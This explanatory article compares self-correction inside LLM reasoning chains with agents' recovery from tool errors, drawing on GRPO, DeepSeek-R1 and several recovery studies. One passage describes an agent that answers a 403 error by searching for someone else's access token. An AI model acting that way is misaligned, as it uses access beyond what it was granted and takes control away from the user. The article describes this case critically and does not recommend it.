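# Self-correction inside reasoning chains as a substitute for resistance from an environment

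## What is self-correction in a reasoning chain, and what is resistance from an environment?

In research on language models, self-correction is any change a model makes to its own work while it is still reasoning, without new information from outside. Examples include rechecking a sum and abandoning an approach to start over. Models do this often after training on mathematics and programming problems. The same models also work as agents that run commands, edit files and call web services. Environmental resistance includes the errors, rejected requests and unexpected changes they can encounter there, as well as the fact that some actions have effects that can't be undone. Researchers disagree about whether practice at catching mistakes in its own text also prepares a model to cope when a command fails.

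### How a model writes, and what training rewards

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineering post from OpenAI, describes how software turns the prompt into a sequence of integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model then returns new tokens incrementally. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the text so far, $p(w_{t+1} \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_t)$, where $x$ is the prompt, and the software draws one. The software adds that token to the text, and everything later depends on it. The model cannot delete a token, so it can correct a wrong number only by writing more text that overrules it.

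The reasoning chain, also called the chain of thought, is where most of this overruling happens. It is the text a model writes for itself before its final answer. Long chains became common with outcome reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole attempt by its checked final result and gives no credit for individual steps. In a widely used version the model makes several attempts at one problem, a program grades each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. The weight on attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

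$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, and each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's weight, including the tokens of a mistake the model later corrected. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) uses this scheme, and its R1-Zero model learned to recheck its work without any worked demonstrations of rechecking.

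In single-turn training, programming problems don't give the model resistance from an environment, even though the grader runs its code against test cases. The model answers once and sees no feedback during the attempt, because the grader runs the tests after it has finished. The test results determine the reward, but the model never reads the output, including any error messages.

The two most important kinds of self-correction are verification and backtracking. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) defines verification as systematically checking intermediate results and backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after finding an error. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) distinguishes them more sharply. It limits verification to the check itself, counts the change of course that follows as backtracking, and counts moving on to the next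 computation as neither. These definitions describe text, and Gandhi and colleagues identify backtracking by token sequences that contradict and replace earlier steps, so "the model noticed its mistake" is shorthand for the appearance of such a sequence. The shorthand can miss cases, as when one model in their experiments made remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" early in training but later tried one solution after another without comment.

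### The agent loop

An agent is the same kind of model inside a loop. In Bolin's account, the model either writes a final response or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting calls. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that the loop supplies "ground truth" from the environment at each step, as tool results or the output of executed code. In this usage, the environment is whatever the model acts on that returns observations the model did not write.

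Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop between model and environment in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. At step $t$, the history $h_t$ holds the task and every action and observation so far. The model, $\pi$, picks its next action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. The environment, $P$, then returns the next observation $o_{t+1}$ with probability $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, which depends on the history and the model's latest action. Training on this loop with a single reward at the end is called multi-turn training. A reasoning chain with no tools has no $P$, since every token after the prompt comes from $\pi$. An agent usually writes reasoning chains between observations too, so a single run can mix self-correction with feedback from the environment.

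*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's output into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and actions, which either fetch information or modify something.

Here are two invented runs, side by side. The number puzzle on the left comes from Gandhi and colleagues.

| | Puzzle, in a reasoning chain | Code change, in an agent loop |
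|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach 32 using 25, 30, 3 and 4 | Make a function cope with empty input |
| First try | The model writes that 30 − 25 + 3 = 7 and 7 × 4 = 28, short of the target | The model adds a line that returns nothing for empty input, then runs the tests |
| Sign of trouble | On rereading, the model writes that 30 − 25 + 3 is 8 | The test run returns a type error from another file, which loops over the function's result |
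| Repair | 8 × 4 = 32 | The function now returns an empty list, and the tests pass |

The text already contained everything needed to find the arithmetic slip. The type error depended on a file the agent had not opened, and rereading the edit would not have revealed that file's contents, though a cautious programmer might have guessed them. The two repairs still look much alike, and the model learns of both errors in a similar way. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. In both runs, the model reads tokens that conflict with its plan and has to write what comes next.

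### Who caused the obstacle, and who reports it?

The arithmetic slip and the type error both came from the model's own mistakes, since the agent made the faulty edit itself. The phrase "self-generated obstacle" therefore combines two separate questions, whether the model's mistake or the world caused the trouble, and whether the trouble is revealed in the model's own text or in an observation. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes a common distinction between intrinsic feedback, which the model generates from what it already knows, and extrinsic feedback, which draws on tools, outside knowledge or outside evaluation. This distinction answers only the second question. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

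| | The model's own text reports it | An observation reports it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's mistake caused it** | Recheck in the chain: "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, not 7" | Failing test: a faulty edit breaks code in another file |
| **The world caused it** | Obstacle foreseen in thought: "the server may be down, so save a local copy first" | Unavailable server: a correct request comes back with an error |

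The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Woo and colleagues give three examples. A data service returns the code HTTP 503, meaning it is temporarily unavailable, and the same request may well work on a second try. An edit fails because the agent left a required field empty, so the request has to change. A service returns HTTP 403 because the agent lacks an access token, so the agent should stop and tell the user.

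Only the empty field resembles an error in a reasoning chain. With the 503, there is nothing in the model's work to correct, and a model that habitually treats every failure as its own mistake would rewrite a good request. Something like this may explain a result from Woo and colleagues, in which five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary error, and one of the five never did. The reason can't be determined from these figures, and the models are small. Repeating a call is also not always safe. An action may have taken effect despite a timeout, so retrying a payment could pay twice.

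The 403 case also shows how error recovery differs from persistence. Error recovery means returning to a path that can still succeed. Persistence means continuing to pursue the result after an obstacle, either by repeating the attempt or by finding another route. An agent that searches for someone else's access token after a 403 is persistent and may finish the task, but Woo and colleagues would score its next action as wrong.

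The columns are less distinct on who reports the obstacle than the table can show. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, for 1,920 trials in all, and injected one tool fault partway through most trials. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, each with an explicit error message. The quiet fault was a tool result of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud trials and 58.8% of quiet ones. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so the true detection rate for quiet faults is probably below 58.8%. A quiet fault comes from the world and arrives in an observation, but nothing in the observation marks it as a fault, so the model has to report it using evidence it did not write.

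An agent can also discover the same mistake either through the environment's response or by checking its own work. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that agents whose output was corrupted by a hardware fault recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. A test that allowed only one answer would have given them no chance to recover. Sometimes the agent saw that the change it intended had not happened and issued a corrected call. In other cases it compared its earlier call with the tool's specification and corrected the mismatch, which is much closer to rereading one's own arithmetic.

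The last of the four obstacles, the one foreseen in thought, is the oddest because nothing has gone wrong yet. It matters most for an oracle, a system that answers questions but takes no actions itself. In the comments under Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), one reader argues that an oracle able to design a fusion power plant would anticipate obstacles and revise its plans as well as an agent would, and perhaps better, since it could not observe and adapt along the way. If so, a system with no environment still gets practice with the world's obstacles, at least those it can imagine.

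### One skill or two?

On one view, error recovery is a single general skill. The model notices that its current path is failing, returns to the last sound point and tries something else, and it matters little whether the sign of failure came from the model or the environment. Soares's phrase "robust generalist wrench-remover" describes a skill this broad. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the view some formal support by treating reasoning and interaction as one learning problem, with single-turn reasoning as a special case. However, single-turn reasoning involves no observations, so it may be poor practice for reading them. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) hypothesises that general traits such as persistence and adaptability underlie success on long tasks. Its simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with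 scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software fixes. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so even this high correlation is weak evidence for a separate recovery skill that carries over from one setting to another.

The rival view is that recovering from outside obstacles requires practice with them. Lin (2026), in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay by a developer who worked on the Qwen models, lists things that pure reasoning models can mostly avoid, including deciding when to stop thinking and act, absorbing noisy or partial observations, and revising plans after failures. Someone who believes in one general skill would object to the last item, since backtracking in a reasoning chain already revises a plan after a failure. Lin's point holds only if failures in the outside world are different enough to need their own training. Zhu and colleagues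 offer some support, because the gains from multi-turn training in their experiments were concentrated in the steps after an error. However, they compared the trained models with the same models before that training, not with models given equal extra practice on closed problems, which a model can solve without acting on anything outside its text.

The four cases help to separate the two views. If recovery is one skill, single-turn training should help with an unavailable server about as much as with a recheck. If outside obstacles need their own practice, the benefit should shrink somewhere between the recheck and the unavailable server. The failing test is useful here because it has the same cause as the recheck, but the model learns of it from the same source as the unavailable server. If a model copes with failing tests but not with unavailable servers, that would suggest that the cause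 of an obstacle matters more than how the model learns of it.

One proposal for less agentic AI is to build systems that reason and answer but leave actions to people. The hope is that a model trained only on closed problems never learns to push past obstacles in the world. It may learn to anyway if correcting its own reasoning and overcoming outside obstacles draw on the same general skill. If outside obstacles need their own practice, keeping the environment out of training limits what the model can do.

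## What recovery habits does training on mathematics and code produce?

Whether practice at self-correction helps a model on other tasks depends partly on what the model learns from it. A model that writes "wait, let me check" more often after training may have become better at finding its mistakes, or it may only have learned to use the phrase. Outcome reinforcement learning can produce either result because the reward depends only on the final answer.

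### How a reward for the answer reaches a "wait"

The algorithm behind R1-Zero is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Given $G$ graded attempts, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, at a prompt $x$, it adjusts the model to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

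Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the attempts and $\pi_\theta$ is the model as training changes it. The ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and rises as attempt $i$ becomes more likely. $A_i$ is the attempt's weight, which is positive when its reward is above the group's average. Clipping removes the benefit of moving $\rho_i$ above $1+\varepsilon$ for a good attempt or below $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one, which keeps each update small. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in every training step, for 10,400 steps.

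An attempt's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At the start of an update, and leaving the penalty aside, training therefore moves the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_{i,t}\mid x, w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,t-1}).$$

Since $A_i$ stands outside the inner sum, a "wait" simply takes the weight of the attempt around it.

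Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier number puzzle, where the goal is to reach 32 using 25, 30, 3 and 4. All four attempts start with the same arithmetic mistake, 30 − 25 + 3 = 7, followed by 7 × 4 = 28, but they differ after that.

| Attempt | What follows the slip | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wait", then 30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 = 32 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | "Wait", then 7 again, and the model declares the puzzle impossible | 0 | −0.58 |
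| 3 | A different combination, which misses 32 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | The model declares the puzzle impossible at once | 0 | −0.58 |

The four weights add up to zero, so the shared slip becomes neither more nor less likely. The "wait" gets +1.73 from the first attempt and −0.58 from the second, so it has a net weight of +1.15 and becomes more likely after that slip. The recalculation that follows it in the first attempt gets +1.73, while the repeat that changes nothing in the second gets −0.58. Over many problems, rewarding the answer can strengthen rechecking in this way, and it favours rechecks that change something.

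A small change to the example removes the effect. If attempt 3 avoids the slip from the start and reaches 32, the weights become +1, −1, +1 and −1. The slip now appears in attempts 1, 2 and 4, for a net weight of −1, and the weights on the two "waits" cancel out. GRPO gives an attempt that avoids the slip the same weight as one that recovers from it. If all four attempts succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

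Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its first answer right and then leave it alone. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that trains a model over two successive attempts at each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the two attempts produced a model that did not correct itself, even when the first attempt was credited with part of the second one's reward. SCoRe did produce some self-correction. Over ten attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark, the SCoRe-trained model's accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash without SCoRe training never did better than its first attempt.

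### What the model brings to training

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI released in January 2025, is the best-known case of self-correction growing during training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Three experts listed ten words associated with reflection, and their count in the model's responses rose five- to sevenfold. The list includes "but" and "however", though, and the responses became longer, so the count would probably have risen somewhat without any change in habits.

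The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a distinct change in how the model reasons. But around step 8,200 the developers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, to 65,536 tokens, and response length jumped, so some of the spike may come from the higher limit.

The "aha moment" that made the model famous comes from a problem about the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. After squaring and rearranging, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. The printed steps that follow square the same equation in the same order as before, so the example shows a restart more clearly than a correction. The DeepSeek team toned down the human-like language in its descriptions after peer review, according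 to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

GRPO can only strengthen text that appears in the attempts. If none of the 16 contains a recheck, there is no recheck to strengthen, so the model has to recheck now and then before GRPO starts. It can get the habit from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, looked for the habit in 40 snapshots of the open OLMo-2 models, saved partway through pretraining. The researchers gave the models chains of reasoning with planted mistakes, usually followed by "Wait,". They used six problem sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

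In 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set, the model recovered from planted mistakes at least once. In 154 of the 240, it recovered at least once from mistakes taken from its own earlier attempts. One recovery is a low bar, but the second test was hard because it used only questions that every snapshot of the same size had answered wrongly. One small model, after very little pretraining, wrote "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" and began again.

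More pretraining helped models a good deal with planted mistakes. With their own mistakes, it increased how often they acknowledged an error more consistently than it improved their accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, pretraining compute (on a log scale) had a correlation of 0.75 with how often a model openly acknowledged an error and 0.26 with accuracy.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a model improves under reinforcement learning partly because it already tends to verify, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. Verification and backtracking mattered most in their number puzzles, and they expect other habits to matter more in other tasks.

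Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, found the same dependence on the starting model. When they rewarded only the right answer, backtracking and checking emerged in just one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics, not in coding. When they also rewarded longer reasoning, the behaviours emerged in all their models and in both subjects. In one of these chains, Llama-3.1-8B derived a side length of zero for a rectangle and noted that a rectangle has a nonzero area. It then went back to an earlier step, where it had written two conflicting expressions for the same diagonal, and eventually reached the right answer. Ye and colleagues add that such behaviour already appears in pretraining data, though less often than plain step-by-step solutions. Reinforcement learning therefore starts by making an existing habit more common.

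### What training adds

Word counts don't measure whether recovery also improves. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested recovery directly in *BODHI* by putting models in difficulty and checking whether they recovered.

The first test used mazes. The researchers taught two models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, to imitate 30,000 solutions from a maze-solving program, then trained the same models with outcome reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes. They placed each model in about 2,500 dead ends, positions where it could reach the goal only by reversing its last move. For Qwen3-8B, the average probability of the reversing move rose from 0.0068 after imitation to 0.1537 after reinforcement learning. For SmolLM3-3B, it rose from 0.0647 to 0.1687.

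After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B turns back fairly readily in some dead ends but never in most of them, a split that its average doesn't show. Before training, the model gave the reversing move zero probability in 2,422 of the dead ends, and afterwards it still did so in 1,824. In the remaining quarter or so, the probability after training works out to about 0.57. The comparison probably also favors reinforcement learning. A maze-solving program presumably takes no wrong turns, so a model that copies its solutions is trained on few examples of turning back.

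Both versions of Qwen3-8B still solved few whole mazes. Out of 500, the version trained by imitation solved 7.6% and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 13.0%. When the researchers blocked every move into a wall, the imitation version solved 62.6% and the reinforcement learning version 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid walls, but it had also narrowed the range of routes the model would try, which put it at a disadvantage once neither version could move into a wall.

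The second test used competition mathematics. Saha and colleagues gave a model the opening of a correct solution, inserted a step from an unrelated problem and let the model continue. In one example, the inserted step solves a quadratic equation for $c$ in the middle of a sum of seven terms. The model ignored this step and went on to the next term. It recovered without writing "wait", so counting reflective words would not have detected the recovery.

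The comparison models here were distilled from a stronger model trained with reinforcement learning. They learned by copying its reasoning chains, so they had probably already picked up plenty of rechecking. The results therefore show what reinforcement learning adds beyond copying, not the full difference from a pretrained model. The percentages below are the share of samples in which the inserted step did not spoil the answer.

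| Model | Relation between the two versions | Distilled | Reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | The second is further training of the first | 7.7% | 13.2% | 5.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | The second is further training of the first | 9.0% | 13.2% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Separate training from the same base model | 7.0% | 14.4% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Separate training from the same base model | 52.7% | 81.8% | 29.1 |

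The 29-point gain is the hardest to interpret, because the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B differ in all their training after the base model. The first two rows are cleaner comparisons and show gains of four to six points. Some of that could arise because the trained models solve more problems. For Gemma3-12B, accuracy without the inserted step rose from 23.6% to 26.4%. Dividing the shares in the table by these figures suggests that about 38% of the distilled model's right answers survived the insertion, compared with about 50% of the trained model's, so recovery itself seems to have improved.

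An unrelated quadratic is an unusual mistake, however. It is easy to disregard because nothing later depends on it, whereas the next line usually depends on a model's own mistake.

The variety of approaches also fell in mathematics. The researchers drew 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and grouped those that made the same mathematical move. After reinforcement learning, the number of distinct groups fell by an average of 2.3 for Qwen3-8B and 8.0 for Gemma3-12B. Saha and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning raises accuracy by making steps more valid and recovery more likely, without requiring new strategies. The narrowing could hurt when someone rejects a model's answer, since a model that strongly favors one answer is likely to give it again.

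### How often does a written correction do any work?

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set out a strict definition of an "aha moment". They saved copies of each model during training and compared them on the same problem. Let $P_k(\text{right})$ be the chance that copy $k$ solves the problem, and let $S$ mean that an attempt contains a change of strategy partway through. Copy $k$ has an aha moment on the problem if

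$$P_i(\text{right})<\delta_1 \ \text{ and } \ P_i(S)<\delta_2 \ \text{ for all } i<k, \qquad P_k(\text{right}\mid S)-P_k(\text{right})>\delta_3.$$

The test requires that every earlier copy usually failed at the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, and that the current copy does better when it changes strategy than it does overall. The three thresholds $\delta$ set how strict the test is.

One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and also trained the smallest one on cryptic crosswords and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. GPT-4o then labelled more than a million reasoning chains. Only 6.31% contained a change of strategy, and 1.79% of samples met the study's full definition.

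Chains with a change of strategy were usually less accurate than those without. In mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. The pooled figures, 2.57% and 16.44%, are misleading because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing.

In mathematics, attempts in which the model changes strategy fail more often than those in which it doesn't, partly because hard problems lead models both to change strategy and to fail. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm either, because a model has more reason to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

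There are two other reasons to be cautious about the result. The definition leaves out the most common kind of self-correction, since a model that fixes an arithmetic slip and carries on with the same method has not changed strategy. The training was also light, and the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so there was little new skill to find. For the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, the study gives two incompatible rates of strategy change, one of at most 0.25% and one of 4.96%, though both are low. The small model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6% when the researchers had it answer again with an instruction to reconsider, which suggests that the models had some unused ability.

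A change of strategy can also improve a chain only briefly, or without leading to the right answer. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tracked the reasoning of eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters represent a word or phrase. They scored each point in the reasoning on whether the current answer was right, how much of the necessary evidence the model had used, and how well the answer fitted that evidence. They then compared the average of the three scores before and after each rethink.

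One puzzle shows the letters M and A inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and arrived at the correct answer, Maine. In its next step it wrote "Let us reconsider" but reached Maine again by the same reasoning, so only the first remark introduced a real correction.

Across all eleven models, Guo and colleagues logged 19,165 passages that looked like rethinking. Only 6,386, a third, involved a substantive revision grounded in evidence. They sorted these into five outcomes, and adding the counts across models gives the following totals.

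| Outcome | What the rethink led to | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The model found something better and kept it | 2,413 | 38% |
| Missed | The model found something better and dropped it | 1,435 | 22% |
| Unresolved | The model found nothing better and kept no revision | 1,073 | 17% |
| Ineffective | The model kept a revision that was no better | 1,119 | 18% |
| Regressive | The model kept a revision that was worse | 346 | 5% |

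About one in eight of the original passages therefore improved the reasoning and lasted. Models that write a lot count for more in the totals. Doubao 2.1 Pro supplied a quarter of the revisions and had the lowest share of functional ones, at 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, at 58%.

The missed cases are the most surprising, because the model had already done the hard part of finding the improvement or conflict. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 60.2% of the improvements it found did not last. In 32.7% to 66.9% of the chains where a model pointed out a conflict, no effective revision followed.

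Still, rethinking helped more than it hurt. In the chains with an identifiable first and final answer, models corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong first answers and changed 33 of 744 right ones to wrong ones.

A model's earlier text seems to be partly what keeps it from correcting itself. Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models after they had noticed a conflict but while they still favoured a wrong answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept that answer 56.7% of the time when it could see its previous reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a summary of the evidence and the conflict, this fell to 25.0%. But the share of right answers rose only from 10.0% to 18.3%, so the model mostly switched to another wrong answer.

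Rebus puzzles also test visual perception and knowledge of idioms, and several of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so these rates may not hold for mathematics. Guo and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results describe how current models behave but not how they came to behave that way.

### Rechecks left over from training

GRPO itself gives a reason to expect some empty rechecks. If a model often makes arithmetic errors early in training and often corrects them after writing "wait", training reinforces the "wait". Later the errors become rare and there is usually nothing for the recheck to correct, but a right answer earns the same reward with or without it, so the reward doesn't discourage it. Such text is called vestigial reasoning, after organs that a species keeps once they have lost their function.

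Training can make rechecking more common even if rechecking never helped. An attempt that reaches an answer cleanly has room to add "let me verify", while one that runs into the length limit before finishing does not. Verification then appears more often in correct attempts, and GRPO reinforces whatever correlates with success, whether or not it contributed.

How much of this text remains after training depends on how the reward treats length. R1-Zero's reward covered accuracy and format but not brevity, so a harmless recheck did not lower the reward unless it pushed the attempt over the length limit. Ye and colleagues used a length reward that favors extra steps. In one of their examples, a model worked out a probability of 1/2 by step 7 and was still confirming it at step 23. Some of those steps took a different approach and might have caught a mistake, while others only restated the result.

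When a recheck finds no errors, it is hard to tell whether the model didn't really check or there was nothing to find. Rereading every contract before signing is worthwhile even though it usually turns up no problems. A low rate of successful corrections is therefore weak evidence that rechecking is useless. Altering the reasoning chain and seeing whether the answer changes is a more informative test. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which some steps that looked like verification had little effect on the final answer, which suggests that at least some rechecking is only wording.

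Planted mistakes are the most useful form of tampering, because they show whether a model recovers from an error. By that test, models do have a habit of returning to a sound path after a bad step. The habit is weak after pretraining, and reinforcement learning improves it by a few points in the cleanest comparisons. Models also turn back from dead ends, though inconsistently, at least in mazes. There is much less evidence of a general habit of replacing a failing strategy with a better one, since the small models that changed strategy usually still failed and stronger models often abandoned the improvements they found. The number of times a model writes "wait" is a poor guide to any of these abilities.

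## In what ways do obstacles a model finds by itself differ from those the world reports?

A model can recheck a sum without changing it, but a command that an agent runs may change something outside the agent's text. Researchers describe these two situations with different mathematical models, and most of the differences between the two kinds of obstacle follow from those models.

### Two models of what happens next

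In *From r to Q* (2024), a paper on the theory of training language models, the state $s_t$ is all the text so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, which joins the end of the text:

$$s_{t+1}=(s_t,a_t).$$

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) uses the same rule, with a reward of 0 or 1 and a fixed token budget. Zhang and colleagues simplify further by treating the whole response as one action that ends the episode. In all of these versions, chance enters only when the model picks its text, after which only one next state is possible.

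An agent's situation also includes things it can't see. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore gives the environment a hidden state, which changes with each action and which the agent observes only in part. The probability of the next observation then has three ingredients:

$$P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_{s,\,s'} b(s\mid h_t)\;T(s'\mid s,a_t)\;E(o_{t+1}\mid s').$$

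Here $b$ is the probability that the environment is in state $s$ given the history, $T$ is the probability that the action turns $s$ into $s'$, and $E$ is the probability that the agent then sees $o_{t+1}$. In the earlier example of the faulty edit, the hidden state includes the file the agent had not opened, so $b$ gives a probability to each possible version of that file. $T$ describes what the edit does to the code, and $E$ describes what the test run prints. The agent chooses the edit, but the file and the test runner determine the test output.

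Mistakes can be hard to find even when the transition rule is known. A chess player knows exactly how every move changes the board and still loses games. Similarly, a model's text grows by a known rule, but the model's judgment of whether that text is correct can easily be wrong.

### New information and usable information

Suppose an agent needs a file from a server that it thinks is equally likely to be up or down. Writing a thousand words about the server won't improve the agent's estimate. If a working server always replies, the agent can find out whether it is up by sending one request.

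The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use the inequality as a ceiling on what processing can achieve: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$. Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $x$ the prompt, $\theta$ the model's weights (which hold whatever it learned in training) and $C$ the reasoning chain. The chain depends on $W$ only through the prompt and the weights, so

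$$I(W;C)\le I(W;x,\theta).$$

An observation can get past this ceiling, because

$$I(W;h,o)=I(W;h)+I(W;o\mid h),$$

and the last term is positive whenever the observation reveals something about $W$ that the history did not. In the server example, the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. The thousand words remove none of it and the request removes all of it.

This ceiling hardly restricts mathematics. The answer to a number puzzle follows from the numbers and the target, so by Shannon's measure anyone who has the puzzle already has all the information in its answer. That is plainly not how it feels to someone stuck on the puzzle. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes account of what a reader can compute. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. The usable information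 that $X$ gives about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise, $-\log f[x](y)$, that any method $f$ in $\mathcal V$ can achieve after seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity without $X$.

Their example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so it carries the same Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text. But a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version and plenty from the plain one. Decryption therefore creates usable information without adding any facts. A line such as 30 − 25 + 3 = 8 does something similar in a reasoning chain. The puzzle already implied it, but once it is written down, the model needs only one more multiplication to reach 32.

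Xu and colleagues write that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing makes existing information more usable but creates none. The dispute is mostly about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true, but usable information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

Practice on closed problems shouldn't be underrated, because it can produce usable information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the examples of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play using only the rules of its games and no human data, and of mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms. They also argue that a model can reuse structures it learned on one kind of data for seemingly unrelated tasks. But their measure of learnable structure doesn't indicate whether that structure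 will be relevant to a given task, so it can't be used to determine whether habits learned from mathematics help a model respond to a failed command.

### Is the check independent of the mistake?

Even when the text contains everything needed to find an error, the model that made the error also does the checking. Suppose a solver gets 20 of every 100 problems wrong. Ten of the wrong answers come from slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and ten from misconceptions, such as a formula the model misremembers. A recheck catches 80% of the slips and none of the misconceptions, since the model consults the same wrong formula again. Assume that it repairs whatever it catches and never spoils a right answer. After $n$ checks, the share of wrong answers is

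$$e_n=10\%+10\%\times 0.2^{\,n}.$$

The remaining error rate is 12% after one check and 10.4% after two, and it never falls below 10%. An outside test that catches 90% of both kinds of error leaves 2%.

The first check catches 8 of the 20 errors, or 40%, but later checks catch a much smaller share of those that remain. After five checks, just above 10% of answers are still wrong, compared with the 1.6% that would be wrong if every check caught 40%. Repeating the outside test also leaves some errors uncaught, because the same tests miss the same errors each time, but that limit comes from gaps in the tests rather than from the model's misconceptions.

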